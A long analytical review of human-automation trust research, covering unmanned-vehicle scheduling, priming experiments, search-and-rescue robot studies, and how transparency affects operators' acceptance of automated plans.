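The first two rows match Clare's hypothesis that high performers started with lower trust and adjusted it faster. But the model assumes that people intervene more when they trust less, so the computer had to assign low trust to the group that intervened most. The result is therefore not separate evidence that this group trusted the scheduler less.

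The other two rows are harder to believe. The average performers have higher initial expectations than both the low and the high performers, and their delay is shorter than either group's. The missions in this group could have caused this, but more likely several combinations of settings fit the data about equally well. Clare interprets the low performers' longer delay as a sign that they had more trouble dividing their attention, but it is only 10 seconds longer than the high performers' delay.

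Fitting the simulation to each of the 60 missions separately gives more reason to doubt it. The fitted values for initial trust ranged from 0% to 100%, and the setting that controls how fast trust changes ranged from 1 second to 1,200 seconds, the length of the mission. Even with nine settings adjusted to each mission, the simulation accounted for only 54% of the variation between missions in the final area searched.

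The model is not very sensitive to errors in any one setting. When Clare changed each setting by 10%, the final area searched changed by at most 7%, and changing initial trust had an effect of only about 3%. The setting that mattered most was the number of search tasks at which the operator's contribution starts to rise steeply. A designer who adapts the model to another scheduler should therefore first measure how much operators' interventions improve performance.

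### The missing variable for goals

Clare built the model partly to address poor goal alignment, but the model has no variable for goal alignment. An early version included the probability that an operator would change the scheduler's objective function. Clare removed it because high and low performers did not differ significantly in how often they changed the function, and because the model fitted the data on area searched equally well without it.

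Clare argues that the model still includes goal alignment indirectly, because alignment influences what operators expect and how capable the scheduler seems to them. But the model calculates both of these from the search rate alone. If the scheduler searches quickly while the operator wants it to track targets, the simulated operator sees no gap between expected and perceived capability and trusts the scheduler. A real operator would object, as some participants in the prompt experiments did.

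Using area as the only measure of performance creates a similar problem. In the missions with changing rules, searching was no longer a priority in the second half, so an operator who obeyed by creating fewer search tasks would count as a poor performer in the model. In the flood example, an operator who stopped searching new streets to rescue a family from a roof would also score poorly.

### High trust in unreliable robots

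A more recent simulation shows how the choice of equations affects the way trust changes. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) models five people and five robots sharing tasks for about 33 simulated hours. Each simulated person gains trust after seeing a robot succeed and loses it after seeing one fail. Messages from the robots also affect trust. Kalluri ran each of five scenarios 50 times.

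| Scenario | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Trust at the end | Successful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | 51% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | 51% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | 57% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | 64% |
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | 33% |

The unreliable robots had the fewest successes but ended with the most trust. Kalluri warns that long interaction with unreliable automation can inflate trust. However, people in this scenario also began with the most trust, and trust rose in all five scenarios. When Kalluri varied only reliability, more reliable robots earned more trust. The scenario therefore shows that frequent failures did not lower trust that was already high, but it does not show that unreliability raises trust.

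In the unreliable scenario, the total trust lost was only about 0.55 times the total gained, even though Kalluri made each failure count 1.5 times as much as a success, because other ways of building and repairing trust remained active. Real people may be less forgiving of failures. When Kalluri compared the model with a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, only four of the eight factors that influence trust had an effect within the range found in studies of people.

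The trust recovery scenario had the most successful tasks and the least trust, much as Clare's high performers covered the most area and were less satisfied. But Kalluri's low-trust team did well because it had the most reliable robots, whereas Clare's high performers made up for their scheduler's weaknesses.

Misplaced trust can arise in both simulations, but for different reasons. In Clare's model, poor performance lowers trust at first, and trust recovers once the operator learns to expect little. In Kalluri's model, trust stays high because gains outweigh losses, and expectations play no part. An experiment could distinguish the two by giving people a steadily unreliable scheduler and asking them repeatedly about their trust and expectations. If Clare's model is right, trust should fall and then recover as expectations drop.

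## Changing operators' trust before a mission

Clare's simulation implied that the vehicles would search more ground if operators started with less trust in the scheduler. To test this, Clare tried to change people's trust before a mission by showing them what earlier users had written about the scheduler. Psychologists call this priming, which means showing people something beforehand that may affect how they later think or act.

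### What participants read and saw

Forty-eight people, nearly all of them MIT students, learned to use OPS-USERS. A third then read a positive passage about the scheduler, a third read a negative one, and the rest read neither. Both passages described the same software, and each contained a statistic and six real comments from the experiment on adjustable objectives. In the positive passage, 87% of users found the scheduler fast enough, and one wrote, "Where can I get one of these?" In the negative passage, 53% disagreed with its plans and wanted to assign tasks by hand, and one complained of "obviously poor decisions".

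Everyone then flew two 20-minute missions, with new rules of engagement every five minutes as in the earlier experiment. Every two minutes, a small window prompted them to rate how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to be performing, and how much they trusted the scheduler.

Clare also varied a graph of how much of the map the vehicles had searched. It included a red reference line, which ended at 53.2% for half of the participants and at 76.6% for the other half. In one of each person's two missions, the graph ran 120 seconds behind.

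### More trust, but no change in the area searched

| Average | Negative comments | No comments | Positive comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust before the missions, from 1 to 7 | 5.1 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Trust during the missions, from 1 to 7 | 4.5 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| Trust after the missions, from −28 to 44 | 9.3 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| Predicted area searched | 68.6% | 62.7% | 60.3% |
| Actual area searched | 62.9% | 63.7% | 62.4% |

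Positive comments raised trust by about 14% over the control group before the missions and by about as much during them. Negative comments did not lower trust significantly compared with the control group. *In search of the optimum level of trust between human and machine* (The Psychologist, 2015) reports that they did, but trust was significantly lower only in comparison with the positive group. Clare suggests that people may raise their trust in automation on someone else's word but lower it only after working with the automation themselves. With 16 people per group, the experiment could also have missed a modest drop.

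After the missions, the three groups' scores on the twelve-item trust questionnaire did not differ significantly. Clare concludes that the effect of the comments wore off as people gained experience. That may be right, but the groups' averages were still in the same order, and scores varied so much within each group that the analysis could easily have missed a difference of five or six points.

The three groups searched almost the same area. This is weak evidence against the simulation, because Clare's prediction assumed that negative comments would cut trust by 23%, and trust fell by about 6%, so the experiment hardly tested whether much lower trust improves the search. Positive comments raised trust as much as Clare had assumed, but the predicted loss of area was only 2.4 percentage points, too small to detect reliably with groups of this size.

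### Why the negative group destroyed the wrong targets

In 14 of the 96 missions, the operator destroyed a friendly target or attacked a hostile one before the rules allowed it. People who had read the negative comments flew 11 of those 14 missions. Clare's test treats each mission as independent, although the same person may have made mistakes in both of their missions. Even if only six people in the negative group and three in the other groups were responsible, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. But Clare's test was one of more than 60 in the experiment.

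Clare considers three explanations. One is that the negative comments may have frustrated operators enough to make them break the rules, though they knew that following the rules counted toward a $100 prize. Another is that operators may have performed badly because they expected to, but their expectations were hardly lower than the control group's (5.3 versus 5.4 out of 7).

Clare favors the explanation that the negative group had less attention to spare and missed or misread a rule. In the fifth minute, that group took an average of 19.8 seconds to answer a question in the chat window, compared with 13.9 seconds for the control group and 12.3 for the positive group. The rules arrived in the same window, so people who answered slowly may also have been slow to notice new rules.

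The other measures give this explanation less support. In the eleventh minute, the negative and control groups both took about 27 seconds, while the positive group took 18. The negative group was not significantly slower than the control group on any of the other three timed tasks. Utilization and self-rated workload did not differ significantly between the groups either.

The comments may also have affected behavior directly. One praised the "superior reasoning capacity of humans", which could have encouraged readers to act on their own judgment, for example by labeling an unknown target as hostile. Clare reports only the total number of errors, so it is unclear how many were attacks on friendly targets and how many were early attacks on hostile ones. Since the negative group's trust was not clearly lower than the control group's, low trust may not have caused the errors.

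### Frequent gamers

Clare then looked separately at the 18 participants who played computer or video games at least once a week. These frequent players were busy for less of the mission, judged new plans faster and reported somewhat more trust in the scheduler. Five of the frequent players had read negative comments, seven had read none and six had read positive ones.

Gamers who had read negative comments searched 66.0% of the map on average, about 10% more than the 59.6% searched by gamers who had read positive comments (p = .086). The negative-comment group also replanned more often, created more search tasks and clicked the mouse more (381 times per mission versus 277). The best searchers in the earlier experiment had also replanned and created search tasks often. Among the other 30 participants, the comments affected reported trust but made no significant difference to behavior or performance.

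Clare, Cummings and Repenning published the experiment in 2015 as *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*. The abstract reports the 10% difference among gamers, but not the lack of any difference across the whole sample or the wrongly destroyed targets. It suggests priming operators during training and regularly throughout missions to prevent overtrust.

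The evidence is too weak to support that advice. The comparison involves 11 people, and Clare chose it after seeing the data. Neither group of gamers differed significantly in area searched from the gamers who had read nothing. A comparison limited to gamers who saw the low reference line was significant (p = .046), but it had only four people in each group.

The full groups searched almost the same area, so the gamers' result implies the opposite pattern among non-gamers. Based on Clare's averages, non-gamers searched about 61.5% of the map after negative comments and 64.1% after positive ones. Both this difference and the gamers' may well be due to chance. An organization that gave all its operators negative comments might see no increase in the area searched and more attacks on the wrong targets.

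It is also doubtful that the comments worked by lowering gamers' initial trust. Clare's percentages imply that gamers who had read negative comments trusted the scheduler about 3% more before the missions than gamers who had read nothing. Clare's prediction for negative comments was close to these gamers' actual coverage, but it assumed a large drop in trust.

Clare also suggests that negative comments may have reminded gamers of a habit of taking control that they had learned from action games. The passages also contained hints about what to do. One positive comment read, "I usually just accepted the plan", while several negative ones asked for more control. Gamers may have followed these hints, and they had time to do so because they were quick with the interface.

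### A reference line that discouraged people

Clare thought the high reference line would raise operators' expectations, leading them to trust the scheduler less and intervene more. Participants were told in training that the line was the average for previous users, but the high line came from the best group of missions in the earlier experiment and the low line from the worst.

The average participant searched 63% of the map and so finished well above the low line or well below the high one. Even the best 17 of the 96 missions averaged 75.6%, just short of the high line.

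People with the high line rated their confidence in their own performance at 2.0 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for those with the low line. In written comments, 79% of the high-line group mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of the low-line group. Some said they had repeatedly changed their plans to catch up, and one had given up on the graph. The two groups did not differ significantly in the number of interventions or the area searched. A demanding target is of little use to operators who see no way of reaching it, and several felt they had no control over the search because they could not steer the vehicles themselves.

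Participants shown the high line also reported lower expectations (5.4 out of 7, compared with 5.7), the opposite of what Clare intended. Clare attributes this to frustration. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it asked how well participants expected the system to be performing "at this moment". Clare wanted to know what standard they held the system to, but they could also read the question as asking for a forecast, and someone who had been below the line for ten minutes would sensibly expect to stay there. The low-line group also happened to include more frequent gamers, who tended to report higher expectations, so part of the difference may not be due to the line.

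Clare had predicted that operators would search 5% less ground if the graph was delayed, but they searched 65.1% of the map with the delay and 60.8% without it. Clare's test, which adjusted for how well people said they monitored their own learning, found no significant difference, although the raw gap is larger than chance would usually produce. Operators correctly relabeled 53% of unknown targets with the delay and 71% without it. They may have been paying more attention to searching and less to targets, but Clare found no difference in their actions that would explain this. The map also showed which areas the vehicles had searched recently, so operators never depended entirely on the graph.

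### Whether persuasion calibrates trust

Clare's comments mostly shifted trust instead of calibrating it. The positive and negative comments described the same scheduler, so for people who started with the same level of trust, they could not both have brought that trust closer to the scheduler's real ability.

Lowering an operator's overall trust in the scheduler can help when that trust is too high, but it does not help the operator identify which plans to doubt. In the flood example, an operator who reads that the scheduler "makes poor decisions" may redo its street assignments, which were fine, and still not check its poor battery estimates.

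An experiment could separate persuasion from calibration by asking operators how much they trust each of the scheduler's functions. Persuasion should move all the ratings in the same direction, while calibration should raise trust in the functions that work well and lower it in the others. Clare asked for a single rating of the whole scheduler, which cannot show the difference.

Even when operators' trust changes in the right direction, their behavior may not change. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes three ways feedback can fail to calibrate people: their stated beliefs may not change, may change too little, or may change while their reliance stays the same. The third happened with Clare's non-gamers, because the comments changed their reported trust but not their behavior.

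Rea and Young (2023), in *It's not what you think*, found something similar with people who drove robots by remote control. In two studies with 49 participants, they described the robot as weak or powerful, or changed the stiffness of the joystick. Each manipulation affected how people perceived the robot, but only some affected their driving. While planning a third study, Rea and Young came to doubt that any interface can be free of priming. The same problem applies to Clare's control group, who had also worked through a tutorial whose tone could have raised or lowered their trust.

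### Letting operators see the tool fail

Training can give operators direct experience of a tool's failures. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared this approach with a warning alone. In the study, 24 engineering students learned to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life-support system with software that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers told all the students that the software could fail and that they should check it. For half of the students, the software also missed two of the ten faults during training.

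In the test that followed, the software handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice the fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the software miss faults in training. When it missed another fault later, the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group seems to have learned from one missed fault what the others had learned in training, but in a real control room that fault could cause serious harm.

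The benefit did not extend to the software's other function, diagnosing faults. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. An earlier study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had found the reverse. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for missed faults.

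These results look more like calibration than Clare's do, because people became warier of the function they had seen fail and not of the whole tool. Training therefore has to cover every important kind of failure. Checking doesn't guarantee a good decision either, since a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at all the readings they needed to recognise that the diagnosis was wrong.

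Better-calibrated expectations do not always improve performance. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, studied 30 teams that photographed targets with a simulated drone. Each team had two participants and a "synthetic" pilot, played by a researcher in another room following a script. Some teams received training that emphasized the pilot's limitations and encouraged them to keep working with it when it failed. Their trust held up better over time, but they performed no better than teams with ordinary training.

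Knowing that a teammate or tool may fail is of limited use to people who have not practiced how to respond. Another kind of training improved performance more. During a practice mission, the pilot set an example for the other two team members by sharing and requesting information early. These teams later took photographs faster and overcame more of the pilot's failures.

Telling people how well their trust is calibrated may not be enough. In an experiment with an automated decision aid, *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* (2025) found that this feedback did not help people use the aid more accurately, but making the aid more transparent did.

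Showing failures can also push trust too low. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) cites work by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. It also cites Han and Ko, who found that obvious errors can sharply reduce trust and that later corrections only partly repair it. Trainees who see a scheduler fail therefore also need to see it succeed, in roughly the proportions they will meet at work.

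General education about AI has mixed effects on trust. The review *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes a study in which people with stronger general digital skills trusted medical AI more, while people who knew more about AI trusted it less. The review also reports that people with moderate knowledge of AI tend to have the best-calibrated trust, and that very experienced users may rely on AI too much.

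Training for OPS-USERS could target the weakness that made lower trust seem useful, which is that the scheduler looks only a few waypoints ahead. Clare's passages mentioned idle vehicles and poor decisions, but none of the comments explained this limit. Trainees could watch the scheduler neglect a distant corner of the map, practice sending a vehicle there, and then work through cases where the scheduler's plan is best left alone.

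## Search-and-rescue robots and trust over repeated missions

Operators in a simulated search for victims inside a building, unlike those in the OPS-USERS experiments, could take over a robot from its planner and drive it by hand. Researchers at MIT interpreted the growing use of manual driving as a sign that operators were losing trust.

### Two operators and 24 robots

Gao, Cummings and Bertuccelli (2012), in *Teamwork in Controlling Multiple Robots*, had 24 teams of two people supervise 24 robots. After 15 minutes of training, each team completed three 25-minute trials. The building stayed the same, but its 34 victims were in new places each time.

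The robots explored on their own and sent back video, which operators watched as a grid of small pictures. An operator who spotted a victim selected that robot, drove it until the victim was back in view, and marked the position on a map. A mark counted if it was within a meter of the victim. Operators could also drive a robot to a place they thought it should search. When an operator switched to another robot, the planner took over the previous one.

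In half of the teams, both people could control all 24 robots, while in the other half each person controlled 12. The researchers also varied what happened when someone stayed with one robot for more than 30 seconds. In one trial nothing happened, in another an alert suggested moving on, and in a third the software switched to a different robot five seconds after the alert. Neither the division of robots nor the alerts significantly affected the number of victims found.

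People drove by hand for most of the 1,500-second session, averaging 1,055 seconds (70%) in teams that shared the robots and 1,167 seconds (78%) in teams that divided them. But each person could drive only one robot at a time, so the planner still controlled the robots for about 94% of their combined running time.

### Why people drove more in later trials

Gao, Clare and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling the Impact of Operator Trust*, reanalyzed the data and found that people spent more time driving in later trials (p < .001). Trial order accounts for about 9% of the variation in driving time. In interviews, many participants said they could not trust the planner because robots kept going back to places they had already explored and left others unexplored. Gao and colleagues conclude that operators lost trust over the three trials and took control more often as a result.

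The interviews make this plausible, but nobody measured trust during the experiment. Participants gave their opinions only once, at the end, so we cannot tell from the interviews whether trust fell from trial to trial or was low from the start. How much people use automation is also a poor guide to how much they trust it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average.

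Learning is a strong alternative explanation. Session order affected the number of victims found, which the original analysis attributes to learning. By the second trial, people had practiced driving and knew the layout of the building, so they had better reasons to send a robot to a particular room. Someone who grows more confident in their driving may take over more often even if their trust in the planner stays the same.

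Boredom could have the same effect, since driving a robot is more absorbing than watching two dozen small pictures. The researchers did not ask about boredom. People who drove more often also reported more time pressure, which does not sound like boredom, but they gave these ratings after each trial, and the driving may have made them feel rushed.

Driving time also depends on what else people have to do. Teams that divided the robots drove for 111 seconds longer per person than teams that shared them, but they spent 124 seconds less talking to each other. Gao and colleagues suggest that they drove more partly because they had less need to talk. The difference in driving time therefore need not reflect a difference in trust.

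An experiment could test whether people take over the driving because they lose trust in the planner or because they get better with practice. Some teams would get a better planner, and everyone would rate their trust after each trial. If lost trust is the cause, driving should rise much less with the better planner, whereas practice should increase it with both planners. Using a different building for each trial would remove the advantage of knowing the layout.

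### Whether the complaints about the planner were fair

In *Modeling Teamwork in Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey describe a planner in which the robots shared a grid map of the building and each robot looked for the path with the most expected new information. A path could revisit places, but the planner gave no extra credit for repeat visits. Each robot then shared its path with some nearby robots so that they could avoid collisions and search elsewhere.

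Some of the backtracking may therefore have been sensible, because a robot in a dead end has to go back the way it came, though this can look like a mistake on a screen. *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that operators tended to base their decisions on a robot swarm's physical characteristics rather than on how well it performed the task.

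The complaints may also reflect poor goal alignment. The planner was designed to gather information about the map, while the operators were looking for victims. If a robot's laser mapped a room before anyone had seen it properly on camera, the planner would give little priority to returning, even though the operator had good reason to go back. Each robot shared its path with only some of the others, so distant robots could also have searched the same place. The researchers did not count how many repeat visits were wasteful, so it is unclear how far the operators' distrust was justified.

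### More driving and more victims

Gao and colleagues also grouped their 144 records, one for each person in each trial, by how many driving actions the person made per minute. They set aside seven records that formed small groups of their own. The rest fell into groups with low, medium and high rates.

The low group found significantly fewer victims than the other two groups (p < .001), and the high group did not find more than the medium group. Gao and colleagues treat driving as a sign of distrust, so they see an indirect link between trust and performance, in which people who trusted a mediocre planner too much left it alone and missed victims.

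But spotting more victims also led operators to drive more, since they usually had to drive a robot to mark a victim. This probably explains only part of the difference, because each person took control 42 to 50 times per trial when the alerts were on, while teams found only about 23 victims in the best conditions, or 11 or 12 per person. People who are quick with the interface may also drive more and mark more victims, whatever they think of the planner.

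The original analysis used driving time instead of the number of actions and found a much weaker relationship. Driving time accounted for about 4% of the variation in how many victims each person marked. Teams that drove more explored more of the building (r = 0.43), but they did not find significantly more victims. One possible reason is that when two people share robots, a victim marked by one is no longer available to the other, so a person who drives a lot can outscore their partner without adding much to the team's total.

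Overload could explain why the medium and high groups did not differ. Clare suggests using the share of time spent driving to approximate utilization, which would put the average operator at or above the 70% rule of thumb. The groups that drove more reported more time pressure, but their overall workload ratings did not differ significantly. The limited number of victims could also explain the result. With only 34 in the building, each one found makes the next harder to find, so extra driving would bring less and less even if nobody were overloaded. The simulation that Gao and colleagues fitted to these data reproduces the plateau, but it assumes that overload cancels the benefit of extra driving.

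### Drones and live ratings of trust

Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues measured trust directly in another simulated rescue (*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, 2023). The 28 participants used drones to find 20 tornado survivors in Houston and bring them water, food or medical supplies. Each person flew four 12-minute missions, two with four drones and two with eight over an area about twice as large.

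The participants set the drones' routes themselves, and the software recommended others. The recommendations alternated between good and poor every three minutes without warning. Poor ones could send a drone out of the search area or through smoke. The software showed two to four recommendations at a time, and participants could inspect each route before deciding. They could also accept or reject without inspecting the routes. Rejecting this way dismissed the whole list, while accepting made the software choose one recommendation at random.

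Participants were prompted about every 30 seconds to rate their trust from 1 to 5, and they could change their rating at any time by pressing a key. After each mission, they filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire and a longer trust questionnaire.

| Average | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors found | 91% | 83% |
| Workload rating, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 57 |
| Times the operator interacted with each drone | 8.6 | 5.4 |
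| Supply deliveries per drone | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Participants found significantly fewer survivors with eight drones than with four, and the difference in workload ratings was not quite significant (p = .057). Total deliveries rose only from about 15 to 16. With eight drones, the same number of survivors were spread over a larger area, which made them harder to find. Hartzler and colleagues think this is the most likely reason participants found fewer survivors, so the results don't establish how much of the drop was due to workload.

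Participants were more likely to accept routes without looking when they had reported high trust. But trust ratings had no meaningful correlation with performance, and they did not differ between four-drone and eight-drone missions.

Trust may still matter in rescue work despite this result. Participants inspected 81% of the sets of recommendations and, after inspecting them, accepted good routes more often than poor ones. People who check nearly everything can do well whether or not they trust the software. Accepting a good route could also be of little use, because the drone first had to fly back to where it had been when the software recommended the route.

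The ratings themselves may have been too coarse to track changes in performance. Participants often ignored the prompts until a researcher reminded them. *Towards a Real-Time Model of Trust in Human-Machine Team Paradigms* (Gibbs, Tanner and colleagues, 2024) used the same data to look for signs of trust in eye movements, but excluded six of the 28 participants because their ratings varied too little.

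### Whether distrust carries over to the next mission

In the drone study, participants who saw poor recommendations at the start of a mission later rejected more of the good ones in that mission than participants who saw good recommendations first. Hartzler and colleagues do not report whether this distrust lasted into the next mission.

*Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025) used the same live trust rating in a follow-up with 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience. Participants in an F-16 simulator directed four uncrewed aircraft and had to tell real air-defense targets from decoys. The software gave each possible target a confidence score, which was misleading in some missions. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in missions where the software was accurate throughout or at the start, and 2.4 in the others.

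Scielzo and Lin conclude that first impressions anchored trust within a mission, but that trust reset at the start of the next one. The evidence for anchoring is weak. As they describe the missions, the one that began with good advice gave good advice on three of its five targets, and the one that began with bad advice gave good advice on only two, so the total amount of good advice could explain the ratings just as well. The order of good and bad advice in two of the missions also differs between their text and their table.

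Trust could have reset between missions with the fighter software and still have fallen from one trial to the next among the robot operators. The fighter software changed from mission to mission, so its last performance was a poor guide to its next one. The rescue robots had the same planner in all three trials, so operators had good reason to remember its faults.

As in the drone study, live trust ratings were not significantly related to performance. Scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission were significantly related to the accuracy of participants' decisions (r = 0.41). However, this correlation combines missions with good and bad software. Good advice makes people both more accurate and more trusting, so trust and accuracy would be correlated even if trust had no effect on what people did.

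In both rescue studies, people noticed poor automation and responded by driving robots themselves or turning down bad routes. Giving an operator more to do, whether driving or supervising more drones, did not reliably save more people. Neither study shows that a change in trust altered the number of victims found.

### What changes when operators can bypass the planner

Trust probably matters more when automation acts by default. The drone software's routes had no effect until someone accepted them, so an operator who ignored them lost only the software's help. But the robot planner kept moving robots until someone stepped in, so an operator who trusted it too much could leave rooms unsearched without making any decision about them.

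Manual control lets an operator correct a mistake without expressing the correction in terms the planner can use. In the flood example, an operator could fly a drone to the cracked levee even though the scheduler's model has no levees. With OPS-USERS, the operator could only create a search task and hope the scheduler would include it.

Driving a robot to a neglected room, however, corrects only that robot. The planner's method doesn't change, and the other robots go on choosing routes as before. If operators could mark a room on the map as unsearched and the planner treated it as new ground, one action could redirect whichever robot was closest. This would suit a fault that affects the whole team better than manual driving, which suits a problem with a single robot.

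Driving one robot also takes attention away from the others. In teams that divided the robots among their members, operators without alerts took an average of 103 seconds to mark a victim who had appeared on camera. They took 88 seconds when the software suggested switching robots after half a minute, but 129 seconds when it forced the switch. Gao and colleagues think the forced switch interrupted people, who then needed time to work out what was happening around the new robot. They propose alerts that take account of location, since a robot near unexplored rooms deserves more attention than one in an area the team has already searched.

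Being able to take over manually may also affect how trust recovers. An operator who drives a team's only vehicle can't see how the planner would have performed, and so has little chance to learn that it has improved. In a team of 24 robots, most stay under the planner's control, so the operator can keep judging it. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) distinguishes automation that is always present from automation that a person can switch on and off, and notes that trust contributes to how much people depend on the always-present kind. Findings from a scheduler that operators cannot bypass may therefore not apply to one that they can.

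Gao and colleagues recommend making manual control easy to use, so that operators can make up for a planner's weaknesses. People who drove the robots more found more victims. If the extra driving was the reason, the results support the recommendation for people who rarely took over. For people who already drove a lot, easier controls might only add to the time pressure.

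## Showing operators the reasons for a recommended plan

An on-screen note such as "leaving a dead end" could have shown the rescue-robot operators why a robot was turning back. Researchers call such information "transparency". It should help operators accept good plans and reject bad ones, but it also gives them more to read.

Many experiments grade transparency using a three-level model that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. At Level 1, the operator sees the software's goal and proposed plan. Level 2 adds the reasons for the plan, and Level 3 adds the expected outcome and its uncertainty. In the flood example, the Level 1 display might read "send drone 2 to the eastern streets". Level 2 would add that drone 2 is the closest, and Level 3 would add that it should finish in 12 minutes, or 18 if the wind picks up.

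*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) compared three levels of transparency in software that recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. Participants gave orders to a mixed team of unmanned vehicles and completed eight missions at each level. The software was wrong in three of the eight because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Performance, trust and usability ratings rose with transparency, while workload and response time did not.

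*Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) found that when an interface based on the same model displayed uncertainty, it seemed less usable but people performed better.

### Why more agreement is not calibration

Researchers report correct acceptances as the share of good plans that an operator accepts, and correct rejections as the share of bad plans that the operator rejects. The table shows four imaginary operators who each judge 80 good plans and 20 bad ones.

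| Operator | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Total accepted | Right decisions | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, who sees no reasons | 64 (80%) | 12 (60%) | 72 | 76 | 1.1 |
| B, who sees reasons | 72 (90%) | 8 (40%) | 84 | 80 | 1.0 |
| C, who sees reasons | 76 (95%) | 16 (80%) | 80 | 92 | 2.5 |
| D, who accepts everything | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100 | 80 | 0 |

Operator B accepts more plans than A and makes more right decisions, but only because most of the plans are good. Operator D makes as many right decisions as B without looking at the plans. If a bad plan can kill people, B is more dangerous than A, because B accepts 12 bad plans and A accepts 8. Operator C accepts fewer plans than B and is right much more often.

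The last column measures how well each operator tells good plans from bad ones:

sensitivity = z(share of good plans accepted) − z(share of bad plans accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. By this measure, seeing reasons made B more likely to accept plans but no better at judging them.

### Choosing between two vehicles

Shayne Loft, Monica Tatasciore and colleagues at the University of Western Australia have measured both rates in a series of experiments. Participants, mostly students, choose which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others can detect it, and each mission weights these scores differently. Conditions along a vehicle's path, such as rain, change its scores. The software recommends one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant either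 accepts it or chooses the other.

The least transparent display shows only how heavily each score counts. The most transparent one also graphs how the software calculated each score, with the conditions included in the calculation. The software makes mistakes by leaving out a condition or getting the size of its effect wrong. If the map shows that a condition adds 14 minutes to a trip, the graph might show that the software added only 10. Anyone who compares the two can catch the error.

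*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) used software that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) tested whether showing how confident the software is also helps. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) let participants choose how much information to see. The arrows in the table run from less transparency to more.

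| Experiment | People | Reliability | Good plans accepted | Bad plans rejected | Seconds per correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (2023) | 193 | 65% or 90% | 88% → 94% | no significant change | 18.0 → 13.5 |
| Confidence (2024) | 131 | 75% | 86% → 91% | 72% → 73% | 11.7 → 10.7 |
| Choice (2025, first of two) | 73 | 80% | 88% → 92% | no significant change | no significant change |

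The 2023 experiment compared a medium level with a high level. It also counted an acceptance as correct only if the participant could tell whether the software's information was accurate.

Transparency helped people accept good plans but did not help them reject bad ones. The 2024 experiment is the clearest evidence, because each of its 131 participants saw 25 bad plans at each level of transparency. A gain in correct rejections as large as the gain in correct acceptances would probably have shown up. Participants made the right choice on about 82% of missions with low transparency and 86% with high transparency, compared with 83% on 20 earlier practice missions without the software. The advice given with low transparency saved time but seems to have done little for accuracy, even though participants had had more practice by then.

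Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of the group's experiments and found the same pattern. More transparency led to more correct acceptances, faster decisions, lower workload and higher trust, but no significant gain in correct rejections. People became more inclined to agree with the software, but they also got better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, so they were not simply agreeing more.

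Other results conflict with this pattern. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which transparency reduced correct rejections and made people worse at telling good advice from bad. But *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review by Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), describes a study in which both correct acceptances and correct rejections improved.

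How much time the extra information adds seems to depend on whether it saves the operator work. The graph in the Australian experiments shows results that participants would otherwise have to calculate in their heads. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their participants decided faster because the display used icons and graphs, whereas other studies had mostly used text.

### When operators are hurried or the software is usually right

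Operators need time to check the reasons they are shown. Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds per decision. The shorter limit reduced accuracy and raised workload. Transparency improved accuracy but did not reduce the harm from time pressure.

Reliable software also gives people less reason to check. In the 2023 experiment, participants with medium transparency rejected more good plans when the software was less reliable, and high transparency removed this difference. But among participants with high transparency, those using the 90% reliable software rejected 65% of bad plans, while those using the 65% reliable software rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues think that people examined the reasons less closely when the software was usually right. The experiment did not record where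 people looked, so they may instead have read the reasons and misunderstood them.

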